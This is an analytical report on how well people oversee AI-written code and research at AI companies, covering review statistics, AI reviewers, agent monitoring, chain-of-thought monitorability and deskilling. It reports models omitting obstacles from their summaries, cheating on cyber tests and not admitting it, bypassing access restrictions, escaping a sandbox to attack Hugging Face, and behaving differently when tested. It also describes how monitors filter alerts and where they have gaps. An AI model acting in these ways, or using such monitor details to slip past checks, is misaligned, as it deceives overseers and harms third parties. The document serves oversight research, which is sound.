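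The researchers looked for three traces of AI use. Some coding tools add a note to each commit saying they helped write it. Some agents submit pull requests from their own accounts. And some tools use a recognisable prefix when they name a branch (the working copy where a change is prepared). By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of pull requests had at least one of these traces.

That is a minimum, because some AI-written changes go undetected. Developers leave no trace of AI use when they accept an AI tool's suggestions while typing, or when they have an agent write the code and then commit it themselves with a tool that adds no note. Some projects also combine all the commits in a pull request into one, which can erase the notes.

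People kept approving changes. A merged change counted as reviewed if at least one person other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks of submission. For changes without detected AI use, the share reviewed was 78% in March 2024 and 79% in June 2026. For AI-assisted changes, it was 71% in June 2026.

Comments fell much further. Reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines of reviewed code in early 2024. By June 2026, they left 1.44 on AI-assisted changes (36% of the earlier level) and 1.82 on changes without detected AI use (46%). Bodkin and colleagues interpret the drop as reviewers paying less attention, which one would expect from the reading-load calculation.

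The 36% is weaker evidence against AI than it seems, because the rate fell almost as far for changes with no detected AI use. Undetected AI use may explain some of that fall, but there were probably other causes too. In October 2025, the rate for these changes was already down to 72% of its early-2024 level, while only about 3% of pull requests that quarter showed any trace of AI. Unless undetected use was already very large, something else had changed in how these projects review code.

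The gap in review rates also depends on how the rates are averaged. The 71% and 79% figures pool all changes, so a few very busy repositories influence them heavily. When the researchers averaged across repositories instead, giving more weight to those with more core contributors, both rates were 78%. A typical contributor's project seems to have reviewed AI-assisted changes as often as others, and the pooled gap comes from high-volume repositories that skip more reviews.

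Much of the fall in comments per line comes from changes getting longer. The average reviewed change had about 366 lines in early 2024. By June 2026, it had about 772 if it was AI-assisted and 603 if not. Multiplying length by comment rate gives about 1.45 comments per reviewed change in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, with or without AI assistance. Reviewers therefore wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each change, a much smaller decline than the fall in comments per line.

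But if a change has doubled in length and gets fewer comments, each line probably gets less attention. That might not matter if the extra length were all machine-generated filler, and the measured length does include generated files, but it matters a great deal if the extra length contains design decisions. The June 2026 rates were similar, at 36% and 52%, in the 332 repositories that were active throughout, so the decline isn't simply due to new projects joining the sample.

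Comments measure understanding only indirectly. A reviewer can read closely and have nothing to add, especially if the code is good. An automated reviewer may have already dealt with the small problems, and teams may discuss the large ones in a meeting. Excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk, only 20% to 26% of merged changes had any comments on specific lines. Without knowing how long people spent reading, it is hard to tell whether reviewers who left no comments were satisfied with the code or hadn't read it.

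People reviewed changes from those bulk accounts least. Forty-two accounts each merged at least 300 changes in one or more of the quarters studied, and their share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. In the repositories that were active throughout, the June figure was 44%, which means much of the fall came from other repositories. The researchers identified the accounts by volume alone and can't say how many were using AI.

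Leading AI companies may do better than these projects because they have paid staff and stricter rules, or worse because their code has probably grown faster. In the open-source projects, the median regular contributor's code submissions rose 2.8-fold, compared with the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic.

### How AI reviewers work

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on old code. The company found that if Claude had reviewed every change, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, before they reached users.

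This is good evidence that an AI reviewer can catch bugs that people miss, because Anthropic's engineers wrote that code and missed the bugs. But Claude would still have missed two thirds of them, and the result doesn't show whether AI reviews better than people. The bugs that people caught in review never caused incidents, so they aren't in the sample, and Claude might have missed many of them. Anthropic also doesn't report how many false alarms Claude would have raised.

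*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of Codex, its coding model. The reviewer checks every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external ones a day. It can search the whole codebase and run the code, whereas earlier systems mostly saw only the changed lines. This access helped it find more critical problems with fewer false alarms.

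The team had to balance recall, the share of real bugs that the reviewer flags, against precision, the share of its flags that are real bugs. It gave up some recall for precision because developers ignore a tool that keeps interrupting them with false alarms. Under its formula, a comment is worth posting if the expected benefit of a correct warning exceeds the effort of having a person check it plus the expected harm of a false alarm.

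For example, suppose the model is 50% sure it has found a bug, a person needs an hour to check it, and a false alarm wastes another hour. If missing the bug would waste ten hours later, the comment saves five hours on average and takes one and a half, so the model should post it. If missing the bug would waste only one hour, the model should not post the comment. When such a reviewer makes no comment, it may still have found possible bugs that it judged not worth a person's time.

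Developers can easily forget the difference. Trębacz says that people at OpenAI had begun to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code was safe to deploy. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. OpenAI saw fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, which suggests the reliance had not yet done much harm. But the company gives no numbers for this, and better coding models could have produced the same improvement.

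Checking the AI's comments also takes understanding. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to grade them, and Trębacz reports that the engineers found this very hard when the code wasn't theirs. Even with familiar code, Trębacz several times dismissed a comment as wrong, then discovered after about an hour of digging that the model was right. The digging must also have taught Trębacz something about the code. People at OpenAI changed their code in response to about 53% of the comments, often with help from Codex. In those cases, AI may have written the code, found the bug and fixed it, and the person may have learned very little.

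When a colleague reviews a change, a second person learns about it. That doesn't happen with an AI reviewer, even one that finds every bug. An Anthropic employee made a similar point about small favours, such as asking a colleague to help get a script running. The employee wrote that Claude is faster, but that each request that goes to it "is a lost bid for human collaboration."

### Whether an AI reviewer shares the author's blind spots

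A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of bugs. If their misses are unrelated, 9% of bugs get past both, but if they always miss the same ones, 30% do, and the second review adds confidence without catching any more bugs. Authors and reviewers can overlap in the same way, because whatever led the author to make a mistake may also lead the reviewer to overlook it. People on the same team share assumptions too, but at OpenAI the AI author and the AI reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks.

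OpenAI's data contain some signs that the reviewer works less well on code written by Codex than on code written by people. In tests on known bugs, it consistently found a smaller share of those in Codex's code, and its performance on that code fell faster when it had less computing power for reasoning. In everyday use, 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people.

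Another possible explanation is that Codex does different kinds of work from people, or that the bugs it leaves are harder to find because it has already removed the easy ones. The second comparison also depends on the developers, who may be less willing to fix code they didn't write. OpenAI acknowledges that the two sets of changes differ and that it has no clean, direct way to measure whether the model is getting past its own checks. It concludes that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code.

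This conclusion is less reassuring because the known bugs in the test came from comments that an earlier AI reviewer had made and people had confirmed. A flaw that every version of the model overlooks would not be in the set unless somebody had found it another way, so the test could miss the blind spots that matter most here. The figures are also from late 2025. Newer models are much more capable, but that alone would not make the reviewer's mistakes less like the author's.

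Another danger is that the model learns during training to write code that its reviewer tends to approve. Trębacz raises this possibility, and OpenAI says it monitors for it. Unlike a shared blind spot, which leads the writer and reviewer to miss the same bug unintentionally, this would be a skill that improves with practice. More capable models could be better at both catching bugs and hiding them.

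Using another company's model as the reviewer might help, but models trained on similar text could still share many weaknesses, and how far their mistakes overlap is an open question. Giving the reviewer different evidence may matter just as much. If a copy of the model that wrote the training filter saw only the code and the passing tests, it would probably find the 200-word rule reasonable too. If it also ran the filter and opened some of the deleted files, it would be much more likely to notice the flaw. So would a person, and opening a dozen files takes far less time than reading several hundred lines of code.

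## From reviewer to supervisor: directing agents and stepping in when something looks wrong

A supervisor looks only at the changes that a rule, a monitor or an agent picks out. This is called management by exception. It works well when somebody has already worked out what normal looks like and problems reliably set off an alarm, as on a factory line. AI research is less suited to it, because much of the work is new and a bad idea can pass every check.

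Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, describes this shift in "Steps of AI Adoption", a July 2026 post that Bodkin and colleagues discuss. At step 3, people step in only when something looks wrong, and the safeguards are automatic reviews and controls on what goes into the agents. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them, and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception." Cherny put Anthropic on step 3, pushing toward 4. Bodkin and colleagues object that neither step includes any check that people understand the work.

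Step 3 sounds further along than Anthropic's grades for its own R&D. In August, it graded about a quarter of that work as supervised by people and most of the rest as closely directed by them. Cherny may have been thinking mainly of software development, while the grades also cover research.

Anthropic recommends much the same to its customers. Its guide to developing software with agents, *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, recommends replacing human review of every line with layers of agent review and reserving human reviewers for regulated and critical code. After release, agents watch the live system. If a measurement leaves its permitted range, they diagnose the problem and write it up as the start of a new round of development. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes how the programmer's role changes from steering one agent to dispatching work across many and stepping in mostly when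 things go wrong.

### What drops out at each step of the supervisor's loop

The supervisor begins by setting a goal, usually in a few sentences, and leaves the agent to settle nearly all of the dozens of details a builder would have decided while writing the code. In the earlier training filter example, the supervisor asked for a higher programming score within a fixed budget. Nobody thought to tell the agents to keep unusual programs in the training text.

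Experienced users try to make up for this before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents daily. They set the agent's instructions and limits in advance, worked out a plan with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Earlier research had mostly treated oversight as watching and reviewing. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. Still, people with less experience would probably find the job harder.

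A plan is short and readable, so it may be a supervisor's best chance to understand the work. But the developers tended to treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. If the agent runs into a problem and departs from the plan, a supervisor who relied on it will misunderstand what the agent did.

The agent also needs permission to read files, run code and use chips. The supervisor can approve each request or grant broad authority at the start. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. OpenAI says more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once. If each of four agents asked for permission ten times an hour, the researcher would have to make a decision every 90 seconds. Granting broad authority avoids these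 interruptions, but the researcher no longer learns from the requests what the agents are doing.

Even a careful approver sees only one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that every step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome the user would never have approved. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI instructed a model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub. The model got past restrictions on outside access and published them there.

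After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the work continue. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. That is encouraging, though the replays were few and came from failures OpenAI already knew about.

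The agents produce reasoning, plans, tool calls and messages to one another, far more than a person can follow. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this record is spread over components that can change or disappear, so it can be practically impossible to find out why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan. The supervisor therefore relies on summaries, often written by the agents that did the work.

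Those summaries can leave out important problems. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the GPT-6.2 models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. A summary that omits an obstacle looks like a summary of work that ran smoothly, so the supervisor has no reason to ask what went wrong.

Asking an agent what it did doesn't always help either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each and caught all five cheating, which means breaking a rule or taking a shortcut the task did not allow. When AISI asked about it afterwards, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). A supervisor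 who relied on their answers would have missed most of the cheating, although AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

Alerts don't depend on the agent's own account, but they are heavily filtered too. *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, in Diario TI, describes the system OpenAI had in October 2026. Classifiers that need little compute scan the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to an AI reviewer, which can pass it to an investigating agent. People see what remains after these steps. OpenAI doesn't yet know how well the classifiers detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they didn't flag. METR and Redwood Research found gaps in an earlier version of OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but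 the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Even a perfect version of this system would have let the flawed training filter through, because the system checks for deception, unauthorised actions and manipulated tests. The agent that wrote the 200-word rule did what it was asked, openly and within its permissions, but made a poor choice.

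If something looks wrong, the supervisor has to step in without having followed the work. They lack what Mitchell and colleagues call "situation awareness", which is knowing the state of the system and what it implies. The quick solution is to give the agent the error message or ask a second agent what happened. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that there is "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read the first one's output, and added that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago.

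Colleagues also learn less. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers presumably get faster answers from agents, but the people who run the infrastructure hear less about what breaks and for whom.

Finally, the supervisor accepts the work. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed generally aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The record of their approval doesn't show how much they knew when they gave it. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop. Companies commonly train models on human feedback, so if people approve work without checking it properly, training could reinforce whatever they missed.

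They argue more broadly that current agent designs make oversight worse, because the agent largely decides what to show people and when to return to them. Their position paper relies on decades of research into older kinds of automation, and the direct evidence on coding agents is still early. But developers' incentives are consistent with the argument. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build pauses into agents so that people can catch up, and every pause takes back some of the time that agents were meant to save. OpenAI has already been adjusting its new monitor to interrupt people less often, which it says it can do without weakening the safeguards.

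### Why a falling intervention rate is hard to interpret

People still have to steer agents a good deal. OpenAI sorted its researchers' requests by how long each task would have taken a person. Agents' success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty from January to July 2026, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. That suggests researchers were still following these tasks fairly closely, although an intervention can be anything from rescuing a failed experiment to adding a preference.

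Over a year, Anthropic staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often, including on the most open-ended problems. Claude's success rate on those problems reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic considers this clear evidence that Claude writes working code.

Better agents are probably a large part of the explanation, but falling attention would push the numbers the same way. If supervisors step in only when they notice a real problem, then:

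intervention rate = share of tasks that go wrong × share of those problems that the supervisor notices

The table gives invented figures for a company whose intervention rate falls from 32% to 8%.

| | Tasks that go wrong | Problems noticed | Intervention rate | Tasks with an unnoticed problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 80% | 32% | 8% |
| Later, if agents improve | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
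| Later, if attention falls | 40% | 20% | 8% | 32% |

The company could find out which of these had happened by thoroughly checking 50 tasks in which nobody intervened. It would expect about one bad result if the agents had improved and about 17 if people had stopped noticing problems.

Anthropic's success rate has the same weakness. A separate Claude judged the sessions and counted one as successful if the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections. If neither the engineer nor the judge noticed a mistake, the session counted as a success. OpenAI's figures are somewhat better protected because they leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. But in research an outcome can look certain and still mislead, as it did when the flawed filter raised the score.

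Frequent interventions wouldn't prove understanding either. Bodkin and colleagues call the intervention rate the closest measure of understanding that the companies publish, but note that it can't separate people who understand the code from people who only react to failures. Someone who writes "that crashed, try again" five times has intervened five times but may not know why the code crashed.

### Research judgement and Anthropic's next-step test

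If agents do most of the work, the companies expect people to contribute judgement. Anthropic says people are still better at picking worthwhile problems, deciding whether to believe a result and knowing when to give up on an approach. In March 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was using AI for experiments that once took a week of coding, but would not let it "design the whole thing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*.

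A supervisor can choose a problem without having seen any of the agents' work, but deciding which results to trust depends on knowing how the agents got them.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which a supervisor who looked only at the 97% would have missed.

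Anthropic has also tested judgement on a smaller scale. It took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposed step was better than the researcher's.

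Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic says this is not a fair contest, because it chose moments when it knew the researcher could have done better. The win rates are therefore weak evidence of who has better judgement overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because the researchers' choices stayed the same while the models changed.

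To check whether the judge was biased, Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A judge that simply favored answers from other Claude models would have preferred them here too. The result doesn't rule out smaller biases, such as one toward cautious, tidy suggestions, which would help the models most when the researcher has done something rash.

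Together, the two results roughly show how far the models had to go. Suppose researchers go astray in a share *w* of their decisions and choose well in the rest, and that both of Anthropic's percentages apply to Mythos Preview. The model would then win 0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*) of all comparisons. It would win more than half only if *w* were above 0.68, so researchers would have to go astray in more than two thirds of their decisions before it made sense to let the model make all of them. Anthropic's researchers are surely better than that. But the threshold falls as either percentage rises, and Anthropic has built stronger models since April.

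A model with these scores would already be useful as a second opinion if the researcher could tell when to take its advice. Anthropic knew which decisions were bad because it could see how the sessions ended, but a researcher in the middle of a session has to judge from the evidence available at the time.

### Why chains of thought and safety tests are becoming weaker evidence

Some of that evidence comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes while it works. If a company rewards a model only for its results, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in its reasoning. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading this text was a promising but imperfect way to catch intentions to misbehave. OpenAI later reported another encouraging result in *Reasoning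 models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

By September 2026 OpenAI's view had changed, and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing". This is partly because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. The company has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to avoid supervising the reasoning too. Models have also become better at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning.

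*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Most of the choices an agent makes while coding take far less than 40 minutes of thought, so an agent could settle on something like the 200-word rule without writing down a reason that someone could look up later.

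*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated." Monitors can still watch what agents do as well as what they write. Pachocki hopes to combine chains of thought with readings of the model's internal activity, but also expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how confident people are in their monitoring.

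Supervisors also depend on safety tests to help them decide how much freedom to give a model. Those tests are most useful if the model behaves as it would in ordinary work, but models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that models sometimes act differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its automated behaviour audits, it found that in 43% of the transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell which way to correct the test scores.

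OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One might have expected them to behave better when they thought they were being tested. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. They are less useful for predicting how often a particular model will misbehave once it has a supervisor's permissions.

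### OpenAI's training pause in July and August 2026

The power to stop the work depends much less on understanding it, and OpenAI used that power in July 2026. That month, a group of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack began during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors. On July 20, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training depended on. It later restored the service with extra restrictions.

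For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. Some other work resumed under stronger controls. Until August 6, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments with Astra, its most capable class of models, went to testing safety and security improvements.

Shutting down a shared service did not require anyone to understand what each agent was doing. But OpenAI stopped the work only after the agents had done damage, and it then had to judge when restarting would be safe. In a later replay, its improved monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check.

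A real alert in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors caught it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, and OpenAI again paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened the barriers. Management by exception worked as intended here, partly because the exception was easy to define. A model in an isolated environment should never reach the internet, but no such rule separates a good training filter from a bad one.

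Stopping also has drawbacks, and the people who decide when to stop have different aims. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, criticises Pachocki for circular reasoning, because Pachocki calls for slowdowns but also gives defence against dangerous AI as the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly. OpenAI has since made stopping more routine. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass a safety review before each new stage of development, and the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

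Stopping one project doesn't necessarily reduce the total work. On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

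Those percentages imply that the other models had been using about three times as much computing power as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving some of their training and experiments to models without the new restrictions, and staff described doing so. The restrictions had the effect OpenAI wanted on Astra, but the company's supervisors probably had about as much AI-made work to oversee as before.

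## How people lose the skills and knowledge that oversight needs

Most people who supervise agents at AI companies today learned the work by doing it. A supervisor who once lost good data to a badly written filter is more likely to ask what a new filter deletes. Agents now do much of the work from which people learn such lessons, so supervisors may gradually lose the skills and knowledge that make their judgement useful, and new staff may never acquire them.

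### Skills without practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits decades before coding agents. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over is harder than routine operation because something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than before. But the operator has less, because the machine now does the routine work that used to provide practice.

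Experienced plant operators change a setting with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct back and forth. An expert who has only watched for a long time may overshoot like a beginner again, and then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own correction. Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. Bainbridge thought operators learn how a plant behaves only by running it and seeing the results, and that lectures alone can't teach it.

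Watching is also hard. Experiments had shown that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings doesn't keep them alert, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is badly placed to judge those decisions, a job Bainbridge called "an impossible task."

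Former manual operators watched over early automated plants. Bainbridge worried that later generations would lack their skills, and AI companies may now be in the same position as those plants. OpenAI's Pachocki used to type every line of code by hand, and didn't even use autocomplete a year before giving whole experiments to AI, The Decoder reports. That experience presumably helps Pachocki decide which design work to keep away from AI, but a researcher who starts today may write very little code by hand.

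Plant operators may have only seconds to act, whereas an AI research team can usually stop a project and spend a day reading the code. For the research team, quick reactions therefore matter less than working out what went wrong, which is the skill that AI help harmed most in an experiment with programmers.

### Experiments on learning with AI

That experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), involved 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. The researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew about the quiz in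 advance, but the researchers encouraged them to finish the coding task as fast as possible.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors. Anthropic, which published the experiment, suspects this is because people without AI made more mistakes with Trio and had to fix them themselves.

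Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
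| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored almost as well as the group without AI and took slightly less time. Those who had the AI write everything saved about five minutes but scored 28 points lower. These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the main result, because the groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working. For example, curious people may ask more questions and also do better on quizzes.

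The experiment studied people failing to acquire new skills rather than losing skills they already had. It measured learning within minutes of the task, and the assistant was a chatbot in a side panel, not an agent that works for hours. Agents might have a larger effect because a person can finish a project with them without seeing any of the code, but the experiment didn't test that.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on the overall effect of AI on learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them, including one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. In that experiment, people who had an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, AI help improved people's results while they had it but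 lowered their performance afterwards without it by about 0.42 standard deviations.

The two studies agree more on who learned. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, the people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, the harm was mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Here too, people chose how to use the AI.

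*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gets around part of this problem by randomly varying how much people had to give up each time they asked an AI for help with logic puzzles. People who had to give up less per request asked for more help. Between the first and last rounds, their scoring rate rose by 1.32, compared with 1.66 for people who had to give up more per request and 1.95 for people who had no AI help. The difference between the 1.32 and 1.95 gains is only weakly significant, so the evidence is modest. But the direction of the result is worrying for AI companies, where engineers give up almost nothing when they ask an agent for help.

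### Doctors who began using AI

Whether experts lose skills they already have is a separate question, and the best-known evidence comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed when it was off (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*).

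*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. This drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

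This observational study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the drop. The review mentions the season, a different mix of patients and longer-term trends. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. A heavier workload alone might have made the doctors miss more.

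A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The 2026 study followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, and these differences are small enough to be chance.

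The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, they were back to about where they had started. They were gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The Norwegian study was larger and planned in advance, so it deserves more weight, but the two results may not conflict. AI didn't measurably help Norway's experienced doctors even while they were using it. Perhaps they never relied on it much, in which case using it would have done little to erode their skills. If Osmani's total covers all colonoscopies at the Polish centres, the doctors there still did almost half of them without AI. An engineer who has stopped writing code gets much less practice than that, and neither study shows what happens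 after a year or two with so little practice.

### Why people stop checking a machine that is usually right

Even highly skilled supervisors may not use their skills. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine without checking it enough, and Mosier, Skitka and colleagues divide the errors it causes into two kinds. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out, and errors of commission when they follow its incorrect advice.

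The supervisor who accepted the 200-word training filter because no check had failed made an error of omission. If the supervisor had opened a sample of the deleted files, noticed many ordinary programs among them, and still kept the filter because the agents recommended it, that would have been an error of commission.

In an experiment described in Aviation Today (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues put 80 students in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. The students with the aid did much worse at responding to events than those with only the instruments. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that a system's design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) warns that aids meant to reduce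 human error may only change which errors people make.

Some trust in a reliable machine is reasonable. Suppose one agent summary in a hundred hides a serious flaw, and a proper check takes ten minutes and always finds it. A supervisor who checks everything will spend about 17 hours for each flaw found. Skipping most of those checks makes sense if a flaw would take a few hours to repair later, but not if it would spoil a training run that takes months. But the checks feel the same to the supervisor in both cases, and nearly all of them find nothing. Automation bias may also be one reason reviewers in open-source AI projects now leave fewer comments per line.

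Managers might try to counter this by holding people accountable for their decisions. Earlier research had found that accountability reduces many other biases, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) describes parallel studies with students and professional pilots that tested whether it also reduces automation bias. Mosier and colleagues had pilots of modern computerised aircraft fly simulated flights with opportunities to make both kinds of error. Varying how accountable the pilots were for their performance made no significant difference.

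Feeling accountable did seem to matter. In a second analysis of the results, pilots who said they felt responsible for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, because careful people may be more likely both to feel responsible and to check.

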